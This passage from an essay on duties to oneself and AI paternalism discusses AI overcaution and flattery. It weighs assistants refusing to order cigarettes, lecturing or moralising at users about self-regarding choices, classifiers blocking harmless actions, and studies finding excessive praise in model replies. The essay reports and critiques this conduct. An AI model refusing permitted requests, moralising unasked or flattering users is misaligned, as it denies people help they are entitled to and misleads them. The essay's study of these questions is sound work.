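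However, a duty that we can waive so easily may not affect what we ought to do. Muñoz compares it to a promise to drive a friend home from the airport when the friend would happily take a taxi. The promise gives the driver a reason not to abandon the friend without asking, but no reason to drive if he can ask to be let off. Likewise, if deciding to smoke is enough to release the smoker from his duty, the duty never gives him a reason not to smoke. Muñoz accepts this result, but Schofield replies that we might as well say there is no duty.

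The reply is less damaging if releasing ourselves from a duty takes more than deciding to. Muñoz writes that we can release ourselves if we take the choice seriously and have fairly good reasons, though he later treats the decision itself as consent. Kanygina is stricter. Consent between two people counts only if it is informed and voluntary, so she argues that confused, careless or weak-willed decisions don't release us from duties to ourselves either. Her example is Linda, who has diabetes and tells herself that a piece or two of cake will do no harm. Linda knows the risks and later feels guilty, and Kanygina thinks her guilt is appropriate.

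Schaab (2021) argues that a decision may also fail if it comes from the wrong part of a person. Someone who decides as a philosopher to skip the gym and finish a paper may not have released himself from what he could demand as an athlete. Leuenberger (2025), in *Duties to the unified self*, objects to the idea that people owe duties to parts of themselves, because a person has interests beyond those of the parts. The man in Schaab's example probably has such an interest, in a life with room for both running and philosophy. Kanygina's view avoids this objection, because Linda can deceive herself without having parts.

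### A lifelong smoker

Suppose a man with no dependants starts smoking at 25 and never stops. He smokes alone and gets a serious lung disease at 65. Singer would call him imprudent. Kant gives little reason to call him immoral as well, since tobacco doesn't stupefy people as drink does and the damage to his health does not by itself break a duty. A Kantian could argue that he is slowly killing himself, though he doesn't aim at his death and many mountaineers take larger risks.

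On Schofield's theory, a smoker's early cigarettes are the most clearly wrong, because they leave him with the most years of illness. The theory gives much less reason to condemn a first cigarette at 85, which will probably do little harm in the time the smoker has left. "It's bad to smoke" would then express a duty that applies to the young and weakens with age.

For Kanygina, his state of mind matters. If he thought carefully about the risk and decided that the pleasure was worth it, he has probably released himself. If he kept putting off thinking about it, like Linda, he may have wronged himself. A strong addiction would make his release less valid and would also excuse him.

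### A person who never develops a talent

Kant's duty to develop one's abilities leaves people free to choose which ones to develop. A postal worker with an exceptional ear for music who has never learned an instrument does not violate it if she reads a good deal and is teaching herself Portuguese. She would violate it only if she made it her policy to neglect all her abilities, and a single idle evening could not show that she had such a policy.

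This case is difficult for Schofield's theory. If she is content at 60, there may be no actual perspective from which she could complain. There is a possible one, that of the pianist she might have become, who would have been glad of her early lessons. But she might also have become a surgeon or a chess champion, and she couldn't have been all three. If each of these possible selves could make a demand on her, she would wrong herself whatever she did.

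On views that allow self-release, she has released herself from any duty to train if she considered music and preferred a quieter life, but not if she just drifted. Even if she drifted, it is unclear that she ever had such a duty, so the case that she does wrong is weaker than the case against the smoker, whose illness at least gives him a definite complaint.

### Whether other people may insist

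Even if the smoker owes it to himself to stop, it doesn't follow that his neighbours may demand it. If Ann owes Ben five dollars, a passer-by may remind her, but he can't insist on payment or forgive the debt. If the smoker is both debtor and creditor, everyone else is in the passer-by's position and would need some further authority to demand that he stop.

Kant believed in more duties to oneself than almost anyone, but he denied that other people have the authority to enforce them. He held that no law can enforce a duty to improve oneself, because coercion can make people perform an act but can't make them adopt an aim. He also thought that a duty to perfect someone else would be contradictory, because becoming better partly means setting one's own goals. He thought we should promote other people's happiness as they understand it, unless they are children or seriously mentally ill.

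Schofield disagrees. He argues that the state, which enforces the duties people owe each other, may also enforce what a person owes his future self, for example by preventing him from smoking or limiting how much he can borrow. Muñoz wonders what this would mean for junk food, face tattoos and unflossed teeth.

The argument also needs the premise that officials may act for the future self. Police who stop a burglar can safely assume that the homeowner would want them to. Officials would find it much harder to know what a smoker will want at 65, since some sick smokers bitterly regret the habit and others say they would do it again. The police also restrain the burglar to protect someone else, whereas here the state would restrain the person it was trying to protect. The duty alone does not justify intervention, though these points may not rule out every intervention.

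This limit affects what the label "wrong" means. If an act is wrong when either guilt or blame would be fitting, the smoker's guilt might make the label correct, even if his neighbours had no standing to blame him. But Darwall ties wrongness to what other people may demand, so defenders of the label who accept his account would also have to show that others may demand that the smoker fulfil his duty to himself. Neither Kant's argument about self-respect nor Schofield's about the future self is enough to show this.

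## Whether such labels make a trained model paternalistic

A model trained on the judgement that smoking is wrong might withhold something a smoker wants, such as an answer or a delivery. It could therefore affect him much more than a disapproving neighbour, who can do little more than nag. Whether that would be paternalism depends on what the word means and on several steps between the label and the model's treatment of the smoker.

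### Paternalism and moralism

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when:

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy.
2. X does this without Y's consent.
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

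Dworkin calls the first condition the trickiest. His example is a wife who hides her sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal. She acts for his good and without his consent, but it is not obvious that she limits his liberty.

People also disagree about when paternalism is justified. Soft paternalists such as Feinberg allow it only if the person may not be choosing knowingly and voluntarily. In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) describes the test as whether the person chose the act "in a substantially voluntary way". Hard paternalists think we may sometimes stop someone who understands and accepts the danger. Both would take a laundry capsule away from someone who mistook it for a sweet, but only a hard paternalist would take it from a sober adult who meant to eat it for a bet.

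A legal moralist, unlike a paternalist, wants to prohibit some conduct because it is wrong or degrading, whether or not the ban benefits anyone. A paternalist who objects to smoking would stop objecting if cigarettes were harmless, but a moralist might not. The two can be hard to tell apart because some people believe that acting wrongly damages the soul. Someone who interferes for the sake of another person's character is a moral paternalist, because the aim is still to help that person.

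By these definitions, a label in a dataset is not paternalistic, because it interferes with nobody. Showing a user a model's verdict is not normally paternalistic either. People who typed questions into Delphi's online demonstration had asked for a verdict and could close the page.

The third condition concerns motives, so we have to look at a system's developers as well as its behaviour. Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to order cigarettes. The refusal is paternalistic if the developers want to protect customers' lungs, moralistic if they are only enforcing a verdict that smoking is wrong, and neither if they are afraid of lawsuits. Since the label "wrong" doesn't record the annotator's reason, a system that simply acts on it is closer to moralism than to paternalism.

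### Four links from a label to a choice

For a label on smoking to restrict anyone, four things have to happen:

1. **Label:** annotators mark smoking as bad or wrong.
2. **Learned judgement:** a model trained on their labels condemns smoking in sentences it has not seen before.
3. **Steering:** developers use the model's verdicts to control another system, such as the shopping assistant.
4. **Effect:** a customer who wanted cigarettes doesn't get them, or gives in to pressure not to buy them.

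The evidence for the first link is good for smoking and patchier for physical risk and idleness. There is also good evidence for the second link, that models learn to reproduce annotators' verdicts in general, although the accuracy scores for ETHICS do not separate self-regarding items from the rest. Researchers have demonstrated the third link in games and in experimental chatbots. The fourth link is mostly conjecture for self-regarding conduct.

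### An artificial conscience in text adventures

Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021), in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, tested steering in 25 text adventures, computer games played by typing commands and reading what happens. Their annotators spent six months marking the morally relevant events in over 400,000 lines of source code. They recorded whether each event was good or bad, whether it affected the player's character or others, and how serious it was on a scale from 1 to 3.

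This scheme records who is affected, unlike the labels in ETHICS and Social-Chem-101. It labels theft as bad for others at level 2. It labels gambling and intoxication as bad for oneself at level 1, along with bad dreams and unpleasant weather, and suicide as bad for oneself at level 3. Having a bad dream is not immoral, so the bad-for-oneself labels are closer to a record of what is bad for the character than to a list of wrongs.

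The agent that played the games learned by trial and error. For each situation *c* and possible action *a*, it kept an estimate Q(*c*, *a*) of the reward it could expect. Hendrycks and colleagues took a classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS and gave it each action as a short sentence beginning with "I". They then adjusted the estimate:

Q′(*c*, *a*) = Q(*c*, *a*) − γ · 1[*f*(*a*) > τ]

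Here *f*(*a*) is the classifier's score for how immoral the action is, and τ is a threshold. The last term equals 1 if the score is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. They set γ to 10, which was large enough that it "effectively bans" actions scoring above the threshold. If "I drink the whiskey" scored above it, for example, the agent would hardly ever drink, even if the game rewarded drinking.

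The classifier's threshold was set at 0.39 so that, in a separate test, it would wrongly flag 10% of the actions that were not immoral. People would find an assistant tiresome if it blocked one in ten of their harmless requests, but in a game these errors don't affect a user.

The artificial conscience reduced the average immorality score from 3.13 to 1.90, a fall of 39%, and hardly changed how much of the games the agent completed (3.68% without it and 3.64% with it). Hendrycks and colleagues write that the reduction was 64%, which does not match these scores. They may have calculated how much higher the first score is than the second.

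The immorality score counts only harm to others. Hendrycks and colleagues plot harm to the agent separately in an appendix and report that the conscience reduced it too. The ETHICS classifier may have classified some self-destructive actions as immoral. But an agent that starts fewer fights probably also suffers fewer injuries, and the plot does not show which explanation is right. The plot also doesn't separate gambling and drinking from getting killed, so it provides little evidence about the disputed items.

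In another version, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the commonsense classifier with a model trained on the pleasantness rankings in ETHICS, and treated any action that scored below a fixed threshold as immoral. A trip to the dentist could therefore count as immoral. This version was less effective at reducing harm to others overall (2.44, compared with 1.90), but more effective at reducing the most serious kinds.

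### Delphi as a value prior

Ammanabrolu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives*, used Delphi in the same kind of games as a "value prior", a source of judgements about actions that the agent has before it starts to learn a game. They trained a small language model to suggest actions, using records of how other games had been played, and gave less weight to examples that Delphi disliked:

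L(*c*, *a*) = λ · (1 − P(bad | *c*, *a*)) · L₀(*c*, *a*)

L₀ is the usual training quantity for one example, λ is a constant, and P(bad | *c*, *a*) is the probability Delphi gives to the action being bad in that situation. An action with a 90% probability of being bad counts a tenth as much as one with a probability of zero. The small model therefore learns to suggest such actions less often, and the agent chooses from its suggestions.

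The artificial conscience in the earlier experiment penalised an action that was already on the agent's list, whereas Delphi's judgement affects which actions get onto the list. If the second method were used in a shopping assistant, which these experiments did not test, it would be harder to notice, because a customer can complain about a refusal but may not realise that the assistant has left something out. It would also go further than a "nudge", which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define as changing how options are presented without forbidding any of them.

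Ammanabrolu and colleagues report 25% less harmful behaviour than the earlier agent that scored best on harm, and 4% more progress than the earlier agent that scored best on progress. The 25% refers to harm relative to progress, which fell from 0.44 to 0.33. Harm alone fell from 1.48 to 1.26, about 15%.

These results do not report self-regarding conduct separately, so a fall in drinking would look the same as a fall in theft. Ammanabrolu and colleagues wanted to reduce harm to the agent as well as to others, and counted both in one score. When they asked crowdworkers about 210 situations from the games, the workers agreed with the original annotations on whether the conduct was good or bad 67% of the time, but agreed on both that and who was affected only 50% of the time. Ammanabrolu and colleagues therefore used only the first, more reliable judgement.

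### Rules of thumb in conversation

*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to influencing what a chatbot tells a user. It is meant to teach chatbots to object when a user says something harmful or offensive, instead of agreeing or changing the subject. It contains 58,137 conversations in which GPT-3 plays a speaker with a problem and crowdworkers write the replies, usually based on one or more rules of thumb.

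Social-Chem-101 supplied 62% of the opening remarks, the commonsense part of ETHICS supplied 17%, and the rest came from a collection of biased and toxic posts. Kim and colleagues took scenarios labelled wrong from ETHICS. From Social-Chem-101, they took situations in which a rule was directed at the narrator and there was cultural pressure against the action, or strong pressure for it. Buying jewellery you can't afford, Forbes and colleagues' example of "pressure against", would meet the pressure condition. Pressure from other people could therefore be enough to make a purchase a problem for the chatbot to correct.

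The labels for the conversations also mix prudence and morality. Workers chose between "casual", "needs caution" and "needs intervention", and the definition of "needs caution" includes both "unethical" and "dangerous". "Needs intervention" covers emergencies, such as a threat of suicide, in which the chatbot should bring in a human. It also covers medical or health issues, and one vote out of three was enough to assign the label. Such a low threshold is sensible when somebody is in immediate danger, but heavy-handed when a speaker only mentions putting off a doctor's visit about his knee.

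Kim and colleagues told crowdworkers to show empathy, suggest better alternatives and avoid harshness, and had other workers check for accusatory replies. They also advised that the art of persuasion lies in making other people want what you want. This is good advice for talking someone out of a prank with a fire alarm, but it is more troubling when the subject is how a man spends his own evenings, because he may have no reason to want what the crowdworker wants.

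To test steering, Kim and colleagues trained a model called Canary to produce a safety label and suitable rules of thumb for a conversation. The most accurate version started from Delphi and chose the right safety label 77.1% of the time. For 600 conversations that Canary had not classified as casual, they then added its rules to the prompts of GPT-3 and a later version, Instruct GPT-3. Human judges preferred the replies written with the rules two to three times as often as those written without them, both overall and for encouraging prosocial behaviour.

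This is good evidence that rules of thumb can change what a chatbot says. It doesn't show how often the chatbot would lecture people needlessly, because the test left out conversations that Canary classified as casual. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Canary sometimes flags casual remarks, and they leave for future work what happens when a rule conflicts with a user's own values. They give no separate results for self-regarding conduct. The judges assessed replies in other people's conversations, so we don't know whether a real user would have acted differently.

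Such a reply seldom meets Dworkin's first condition, since it leaves the user free to carry on, but it may still be moralising. Kim and colleagues define prosocial behaviour as benefiting others or society, but count following social norms as one of its basic forms. A chatbot could then tell a solitary smoker to follow the norm against smoking even if doing so helps neither him nor anyone else.

### What has replaced these systems

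These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies usually train assistants today. After training on general text, people compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and its predictions serve as a reward in further training. Developers often add examples generated from a written specification or constitution that sets out how the assistant should behave.

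None of this requires a list of acts labelled good or bad, so a verdict in Social-Chem-101 does not directly shape a current assistant's replies. Preference data could still carry a similar ambiguity. A rater who prefers the reply that tells a smoker to stop may want to protect the smoker's health or may just disapprove of him, and the recorded preference would be the same. This is a conjecture, and testing it would require a study of raters' reasons.

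OpenAI and Anthropic both have stated policies against lecturing users. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and not to be preachy when refusing a request. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic lists moralising to people who have not asked for ethical guidance among the faults of an over-cautious assistant. It also tells its model, Claude, to lean towards respecting a person's autonomy when a legal activity would endanger only that person. This is fairly close to Mill's position, since Claude may express concern but should leave the decision to the user. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and the models may behave differently.

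### Whether current models tell imprudent from wrong

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied 14 models whose internal workings can be inspected, ranging from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by a few words, with one phrase better than the other in morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or quality of reasoning. Five annotators checked the pairs without knowing the intended standard. The 227 pairs that passed included 80 moral pairs, 37 prudential pairs and some controls that involved no judgement of anyone's conduct.

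Liga and colleagues then looked for the attention heads that affect a model's verdict. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the point where the model chooses the next one. The researchers copied a head's output from one version of a phrase into the other and measured how far the answer moved. The heads that mattered most for moral verdicts accounted for almost the same share of the effect on non-moral judgements of conduct, so the models use largely the same heads to judge a theft and a risky shortcut. The ratio between the two shares was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

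On 400 scenarios from ETHICS, removing the same heads reduced the difference between the model's responses to acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%. Removing ten randomly chosen heads reduced it by only 1% to 3%.

However, the models can name the standard when prompted for it. Given a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they preferred the annotators' answer for 81% to 92% of prompts. Their verdicts also often gave more weight to harm to others than to the same harm to oneself. A model that calls smoking "bad" may therefore contain the information that smoking is a matter of prudence, even though its verdict does not express it.

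*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) need not conflict with this. It compared moral concerns with a matched set of non-moral concepts and reports that models represent different moral concerns with a shared component specific to morality. A model can represent a subject as moral and still use general machinery to reach a verdict on it. Liga and colleagues also found that information about the standard had some influence on moral verdicts. In seven of the eight models they tested, removing that information weakened the preference for the morally better version by 2% to 11%.

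These results may not apply to commercial assistants, because Liga and colleagues gave the models text to complete instead of using a chatbot format. They also did not include personal choice among the standards they tested, so a model that correctly classifies a solo climb as a question of prudence may still not treat it as the climber's own business.

### Unrequested lectures and excessive praise

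Some evidence suggests that training can make a model more likely to issue commands. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model trained by reward on moral dilemmas moved from exploring a question to giving categorical verdicts. On its second pass through the dilemmas, it used fewer words such as "because" and "though" and drew more conclusions with "must". One of the dilemmas concerned execution by the state, a very different subject from smoking on a balcony. A model that learned this style could also use it for questions about diet, but the change in style does not show that it would.

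Other findings suggest the opposite. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) found that general-purpose language models missed a lot of moral content that specially trained classifiers detected, particularly content about loyalty and sanctity. Sanctity is the concern most likely to motivate a condemnation of gluttony. A model that fails to notice it may be less likely to moralise about food, although detecting moral language in a text is a different task from judging a user.

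Flattery is also common. Human annotators for *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) found excessive or unwarranted praise in 49.6% of GPT-5.4's responses to moral reasoning tasks and 29.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. For questions about economics, the figures were 0% and 3.8%. This does not rule out lecturing, since the same assistant could praise or lecture depending on what a user says. None of these studies measures how often current assistants give unrequested lectures about smoking, food or idleness.

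### Effects on people's choices

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that an assistant could distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle. In some conversations, the assistant acted as a moral arbiter, calling people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" and telling the user what to do about those relationships without asking what the user valued.

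In many of the troubling conversations, users wanted the assistant to decide. Some asked its permission for everyday decisions, including ones about money and physical safety. Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe risk of distortion more positively than average. If a woman asks an assistant whether she may have a second glass of wine and accepts its answer, she has consented, so Dworkin's second condition is not met. Sharma and colleagues would still be concerned if the answer replaced her own values, even if it was meant to help her.

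Their study mainly measures the potential for such effects. They found some people who sent messages an assistant had written and later regretted it, so an assistant can influence what people do. But those cases don't involve labels on self-regarding conduct, and nobody has traced a person's decision to give up smoking, a climb or an idle afternoon back to such a label.

Developers could try to protect autonomy directly. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) scores replies for helpfulness and support for autonomy, and subtracts points for coercion and for encouraging dependence. Choosing replies by this combined score raised it by 0.25 compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while supportiveness stayed about the same. This shows that developers can train a model to respect autonomy as well as to care, though the score comes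 from the paper's own benchmark and does not measure how people's lives went.

### "Dangerous" and "wrong"

There is a good practical case for not worrying about which word an assistant uses to discourage imprudent conduct. If a teenager asks whether to eat a laundry capsule, any negative answer may prevent an injury, whether the assistant calls the act wrong, dangerous or stupid. A needless warning usually takes only a few seconds to read, which is a small harm compared with a death that a warning could have prevented. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), which discusses how assistants respond to vulnerable people, makes the related point that an assistant gives up a duty of care when it complies uncritically.

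The reply is that calling an act wrong condemns it without giving the person the information that a warning of danger would. A climber who hears that a route is dangerous can ask how dangerous it is, compare the risk with what the climb is worth to her, and take a rope. If she hears only that the climb is wrong, she learns nothing about the risk. Feinberg's soft paternalism also supports warning her of the danger, since it allows us to give people information and point out mistakes in their reasoning, as long as we then respect a voluntary choice. Calling the climb wrong would be informative if she had small children and had forgotten what she owed them, but then the assistant should mention the children.

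Wording may also affect whether people listen. In an experiment in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026), participants compared replies with the same substance. They preferred the replies that engaged more openly with the other person's view, and expected users to be more likely to listen to those replies. This support is indirect, because the experiment measured expectations and did not compare "dangerous" with "wrong". *Adaptive Capitulation* adds that people may abandon an overly restrictive assistant or find ways around it, in which case they miss even useful warnings.

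Calling an act dangerous is not neutral either. Sunstein counts warnings as nudges. An assistant that mentioned lung cancer whenever someone asked about cigars would be nagging, even if everything it said was true. *Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve their users' well-being, accepts that such training risks paternalism. It proposes letting users choose and reverse such settings, but concedes that defaults and framing would still steer them.

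The practical case for warnings is therefore sound, but it does not justify the label "wrong". A developer who knows that an act mainly endangers the user can have the assistant mention the risk and then help. If the act endangers somebody else, refusing may be better. A developer who knows only that annotators called both smoking and drunk driving wrong has to treat the two alike or find another way to tell them apart.

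## Adding "personal choice" and "not a moral question" to annotation tasks

Annotators who mark smoking as wrong may have done so because they lacked a better option. Dataset designers could add two options, "personal choice" and "not a moral question". An annotator can sensibly accept one and reject the other, even though they sound alike.

### What the two answers mean

An annotator might read that a woman got a tattoo of a heron. The label "personal choice" means that the decision was hers and that nobody may blame her for it or interfere. This is a moral judgement, partly about other people, because it implies that her relatives would be wrong to punish her. The label "not a moral question" means that right and wrong apply no more to a tattoo than to a chess opening. It leaves open whether anyone may interfere.

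Some cases fit only one of the answers "personal choice" and "not a moral question". Giving a kidney to a stranger is a personal choice, since nobody may demand it, but it is also a moral matter, and most people admire it. The font used in a company's letters is not a moral question, but it is not each employee's personal choice either, since the company may tell its staff which one to use.

Even if no moral rule forbids the tattoo, "not a moral question" and "personal choice" imply different kinds of permission. In *Norm and Action* (1963), the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright calls a permission weak if there is merely no rule against the act, and strong if an authority has considered the act and decided to allow it. "Not a moral question" implies at most a weak permission, while "personal choice" implies something closer to a strong one, together with a demand that others leave the woman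 alone.

"Personal choice" and "not a moral question" both differ from "neutral", which places an act such as getting a tattoo halfway between good and bad and so assumes that the scale applies to it. "Unsure" describes the annotator's state of mind. "It depends" means that the text omits a fact that matters, such as whether the person getting the tattoo is 14. If a form has only one middle answer, annotators have to use it for all five.

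### Labels for texts without moral language

Researchers who study moral language have used a "non-moral" label for years. In *Acquiring Background Knowledge to Improve Moral Value Prediction* (2017), trained coders gave it to 713 (17%) of 4,191 tweets about Hurricane Sandy. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, a collection of 35,108 tweets used in *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), has the same label, and so does *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus* (2024) for Chinese posts.

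The label is much more common in *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022). Annotators labelled 10,220 of its 16,123 comments (63%) non-moral by majority vote. The share is 34% on r/AmITheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 86% on a forum about nostalgia. The overall share would probably be higher in a random sample, because Trager and colleagues deliberately included many comments with moral vocabulary.

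The non-moral label describes a text's language, so these figures don't show how many acts people place outside morality. Under Trager and colleagues' guide, "Yes I think that's correct" is non-moral, while "What he did was absolutely wrong" is "thin morality", a moral judgement that gives no particular ground. An annotator who considers smoking a sin would presumably still label a comment that said only "I smoke two packs a day" as non-moral.

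Two features of the guide are worth copying. Annotators must check a comment for six kinds of moral concern, and then for thin morality, before they can label it non-moral. They also rate their confidence separately, so they don't have to express uncertainty through their choice of label.

The guide also illustrates a weakness of leftover categories, since what counts as non-moral can depend on which moral concerns the designers have listed. In its example, a tweet about protesters chanting "No justice, no peace" was "non-moral" in the Twitter corpus but falls under "proportionality" in the newer scheme.

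Researchers who reuse a dataset can also discard a new label. To combine three datasets, *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023) treats the "thin morality" label as a zero on every moral foundation. A comment that calls something wrong without saying why can then have the same scores as a comment that makes no moral judgment.

### Verdicts that blame nobody

Voters on r/AmITheAsshole can blame the poster, the other party, everybody or nobody, or they can ask for more information, which is a proper way to say "it depends". The verdict that blames nobody, "no assholes here", means that everyone in the quarrel behaved acceptably, so it is closer to "permissible" than to "not a moral question".

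Some tests for AI models have a single answer for conduct that raises no moral question and conduct that raises one but is justified. *MM-MoralBench* (2024) shows a model a picture of some behaviour and asks which of six moral foundations it violates, with "not morally wrong" as a further option. That option would fit a man painting his fence, which raises no moral question, as well as a doctor who justifiably breaks a confidence to save a life.

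*Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses a five-level scale of moral intensity, where zero means "everyday behavior with no clear moral weight". This is clearer than "neutral". But an act with serious reasons on both sides has no suitable level, since zero would make it look trivial.

### Tests of what matters morally

Some researchers have recently asked models to identify the morally relevant features of a case as well as give a verdict. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) asked six models and a group of people to list the morally relevant features of a scenario, weigh them, give reasons, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. For 12 scenarios from earlier publications, 590 assessors compared the answers in pairs, and four of the models did better than the people at identifying relevant features. When Kilov and colleagues wrote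 new scenarios that mixed relevant features with irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more favourable result for eight models. Irrelevant details often changed how many features a model listed, but the lists' content stayed much the same. *MoReBench* (2025) also includes in its scoring guidance whether a response avoids highlighting morally irrelevant factors.

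These tests mostly assume that something in each scenario matters morally. Kilov and colleagues required the weights to add up to 100, so a respondent who thought nothing in a scenario was morally relevant could not use the weights to say so.

Liga and colleagues came closer to asking a separate question about scope. Their five annotators compared two versions of a phrase and said whether the difference involved a judgement of anyone's action, choice or work. If it did, they gave separate ratings from 0 to 3 for how far the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. An annotator can therefore record that an act is mainly imprudent and slightly immoral. An earlier version of the form allowed only a single standard, but Liga and colleagues replaced it before anyone had returned a copy. The form has no question about whether other people may interfere,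 and so no equivalent of "personal choice".

### A form in two stages

An annotation form for moral datasets could combine these features with the criterion questions of domain theory. Annotators would first identify the kind of case and then judge it, and every annotator would answer every question.

| Stage | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who bears the direct effects of the act? | Only the person who acts; others who have freely agreed; others who have not agreed; the text does not say |
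| 1 | Does the act raise a moral question? | Yes; no, this is not a moral question |
| 2 | What kind of fault is it, if any? Tick all that apply and mark the main one. | Morally wrong; rude; imprudent; none |
| 2 | May other people rightly blame the person, or stop or penalise them? | Blame; stop or penalise; neither, because this is a personal choice; neither, for another reason |
| 2 | How confident are you, and would any missing fact change your answers? | Very, somewhat or not confident; a few words on the missing fact |

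The question about effects comes first because people can often answer it without settling the moral issue. Annotators of the Jiminy Cricket games similarly marked harm to the player's character separately from harm to others. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators labelled 100 dilemmas. They agreed almost perfectly on what benefited the person described (0.92 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on which decision was preferable (0.32 to 0.36). However, they could read a description of the consequences, which a one-line item about smoking doesn't provide.

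An annotator who answers "not a moral question" can still tick "rude" or "imprudent", but ticking "morally wrong" would contradict that answer, and a program could prompt them to reconsider. The questions about fault and blame are separate so that a follower of Kant, for example, can mark wasting one's talents as morally wrong and still answer "neither, for another reason".

### One hundred invented annotators

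The numbers in this example are invented. A hundred annotators read "A man eats fast food every day". Their opinions stay the same, so any change in their labels comes from the annotation form.

| Opinion | Annotators (invented) | Two-option form | Moral question? | Main fault | What others may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is ruining his health, but that is his own business | 48 | Bad | No | Imprudent | Neither: personal choice |
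| He is ruining his health, and somebody should stop him | 8 | Bad | No | Imprudent | Stop or penalise |
| Gluttony is a sin, and people should tell him so | 9 | Bad | Yes | Morally wrong | Blame |
| He has every right to enjoy himself, and does no wrong | 23 | Not bad | Yes | None | Neither: personal choice |
| What he eats is a matter of taste | 12 | Not bad | No | None | Neither: personal choice |

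On the two-option form, 65 annotators answer "bad", so that is the majority label. On the longer form, 56 call the diet imprudent and only nine call it morally wrong. 83 say it is a personal choice, and 68 say it is not a moral question. These totals overlap because they come from different questions.

Separate questions are better than one list with four answers ("wrong", "imprudent", "personal choice" and "not a moral question"), because the result of a single list depends on which of their beliefs people happen to report. The 48 people in the top row believe the last three answers at once, but would have to pick one. If 18 picked "imprudent", 20 "personal choice" and 10 "not a moral question", the most common label overall would be "personal choice", with 43 votes against 26 for "imprudent". If all 48 picked "imprudent", that label would win, with 56 votes against 23 for "personal choice".

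Even with the added options, most annotators may still label self-regarding conduct immoral. If 60 of the 100 annotators thought gluttony was a sin, the majority label would be "morally wrong", which would be better evidence of moral condemnation than "bad" is now.

### An easy way out

A tired annotator might choose "not a moral question" to avoid thinking. Survey researchers have studied a similar problem with "no opinion". The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls it "satisficing" when respondents settle for an acceptable answer instead of working out what they think. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002), Krosnick and colleagues analysed nine experiments in household surveys. People with less education and people who put little effort into the survey were the most likely to choose "no opinion", and respondents chose it more often on later questions. Leaving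 the option out did not reduce the quality of the answers, as measured by how consistent they were over time and how they varied with changes in the question. Many people who choose "no opinion" therefore seem to have opinions they could have reported.

Survey evidence also supports letting annotators decline to make a moral judgement. In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion on it. Annotators who have never thought of lunch as a moral matter may likewise judge it right or wrong because they have to give an answer.

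"Not a moral question" is an opinion, and most annotators in the fast-food example hold it sincerely. Designers therefore have a better reason to offer it than to offer "no opinion", but they should make sure that choosing it saves no effort. In Liga and colleagues' form, annotators could skip the five ratings by saying that nobody's conduct was at issue. This probably did little damage with five carefully instructed people, but it would tempt crowdworkers paid a fixed amount per item. The two-stage form does not have this shortcut. Designers could also include a few thefts and a few choices of font, and recheck the work of anyone who gives the same answer to both.

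### Agreement and cost

Annotators usually agree less when they have more categories to choose from. If we pick two of the invented annotators at random, the chance that they give the same answer is 54% on the two-option form and 44% on the question about the main fault. Nobody's opinion has changed, but on the two-option form some annotators with different opinions had to give the same answer. On the question about what others may do, the chance of agreement is 70%.

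Real data show a similar pattern. Liga and colleagues' annotators agreed less when they had to distinguish five standards (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.738) than when they only had to distinguish moral, other normative and purely descriptive differences (0.851). They had the most trouble with prudence. Liga and colleagues wrote 41 pairs to illustrate it, and 37 passed the test of being about a norm other than morality. However, at least four of the five annotators rated prudence highest and gave it at least 2 out of 3 for only 15 pairs. All 24 pairs about evidence met the equivalent requirement. We should therefore trust the label "not morally wrong" more than "imprudent", and designers might keep "imprudent" only where most annotators choose it.

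Longer forms also take more time to complete. Liga and colleagues told their annotators to expect about two hours for 225 pairs, or roughly half a minute each. At that speed, annotating the 292,000 rules in Social-Chem-101 would take about 2,600 hours with one annotator per rule and about 13,000 with five. Training adds more time; Trager and colleagues trained 27 students for two months, then relied on the best five for most of the work. Annotators would need less time if they used the long form only for items that already have a negative label and mention no harm to anyone else.

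Liga and colleagues also had three language models fill in the form to check additional pairs, which cost about $8.50. Each model's answers matched the human annotators' well enough to pass a formal test. But the models agreed with one another much more than people do (0.95 against 0.74), and as a group they would have kept 14 of the 15 pairs that the people had rejected. A dataset labelled this way might be cheap and consistent but miss the disagreement that the extra options were meant to reveal.

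### Options that take a side

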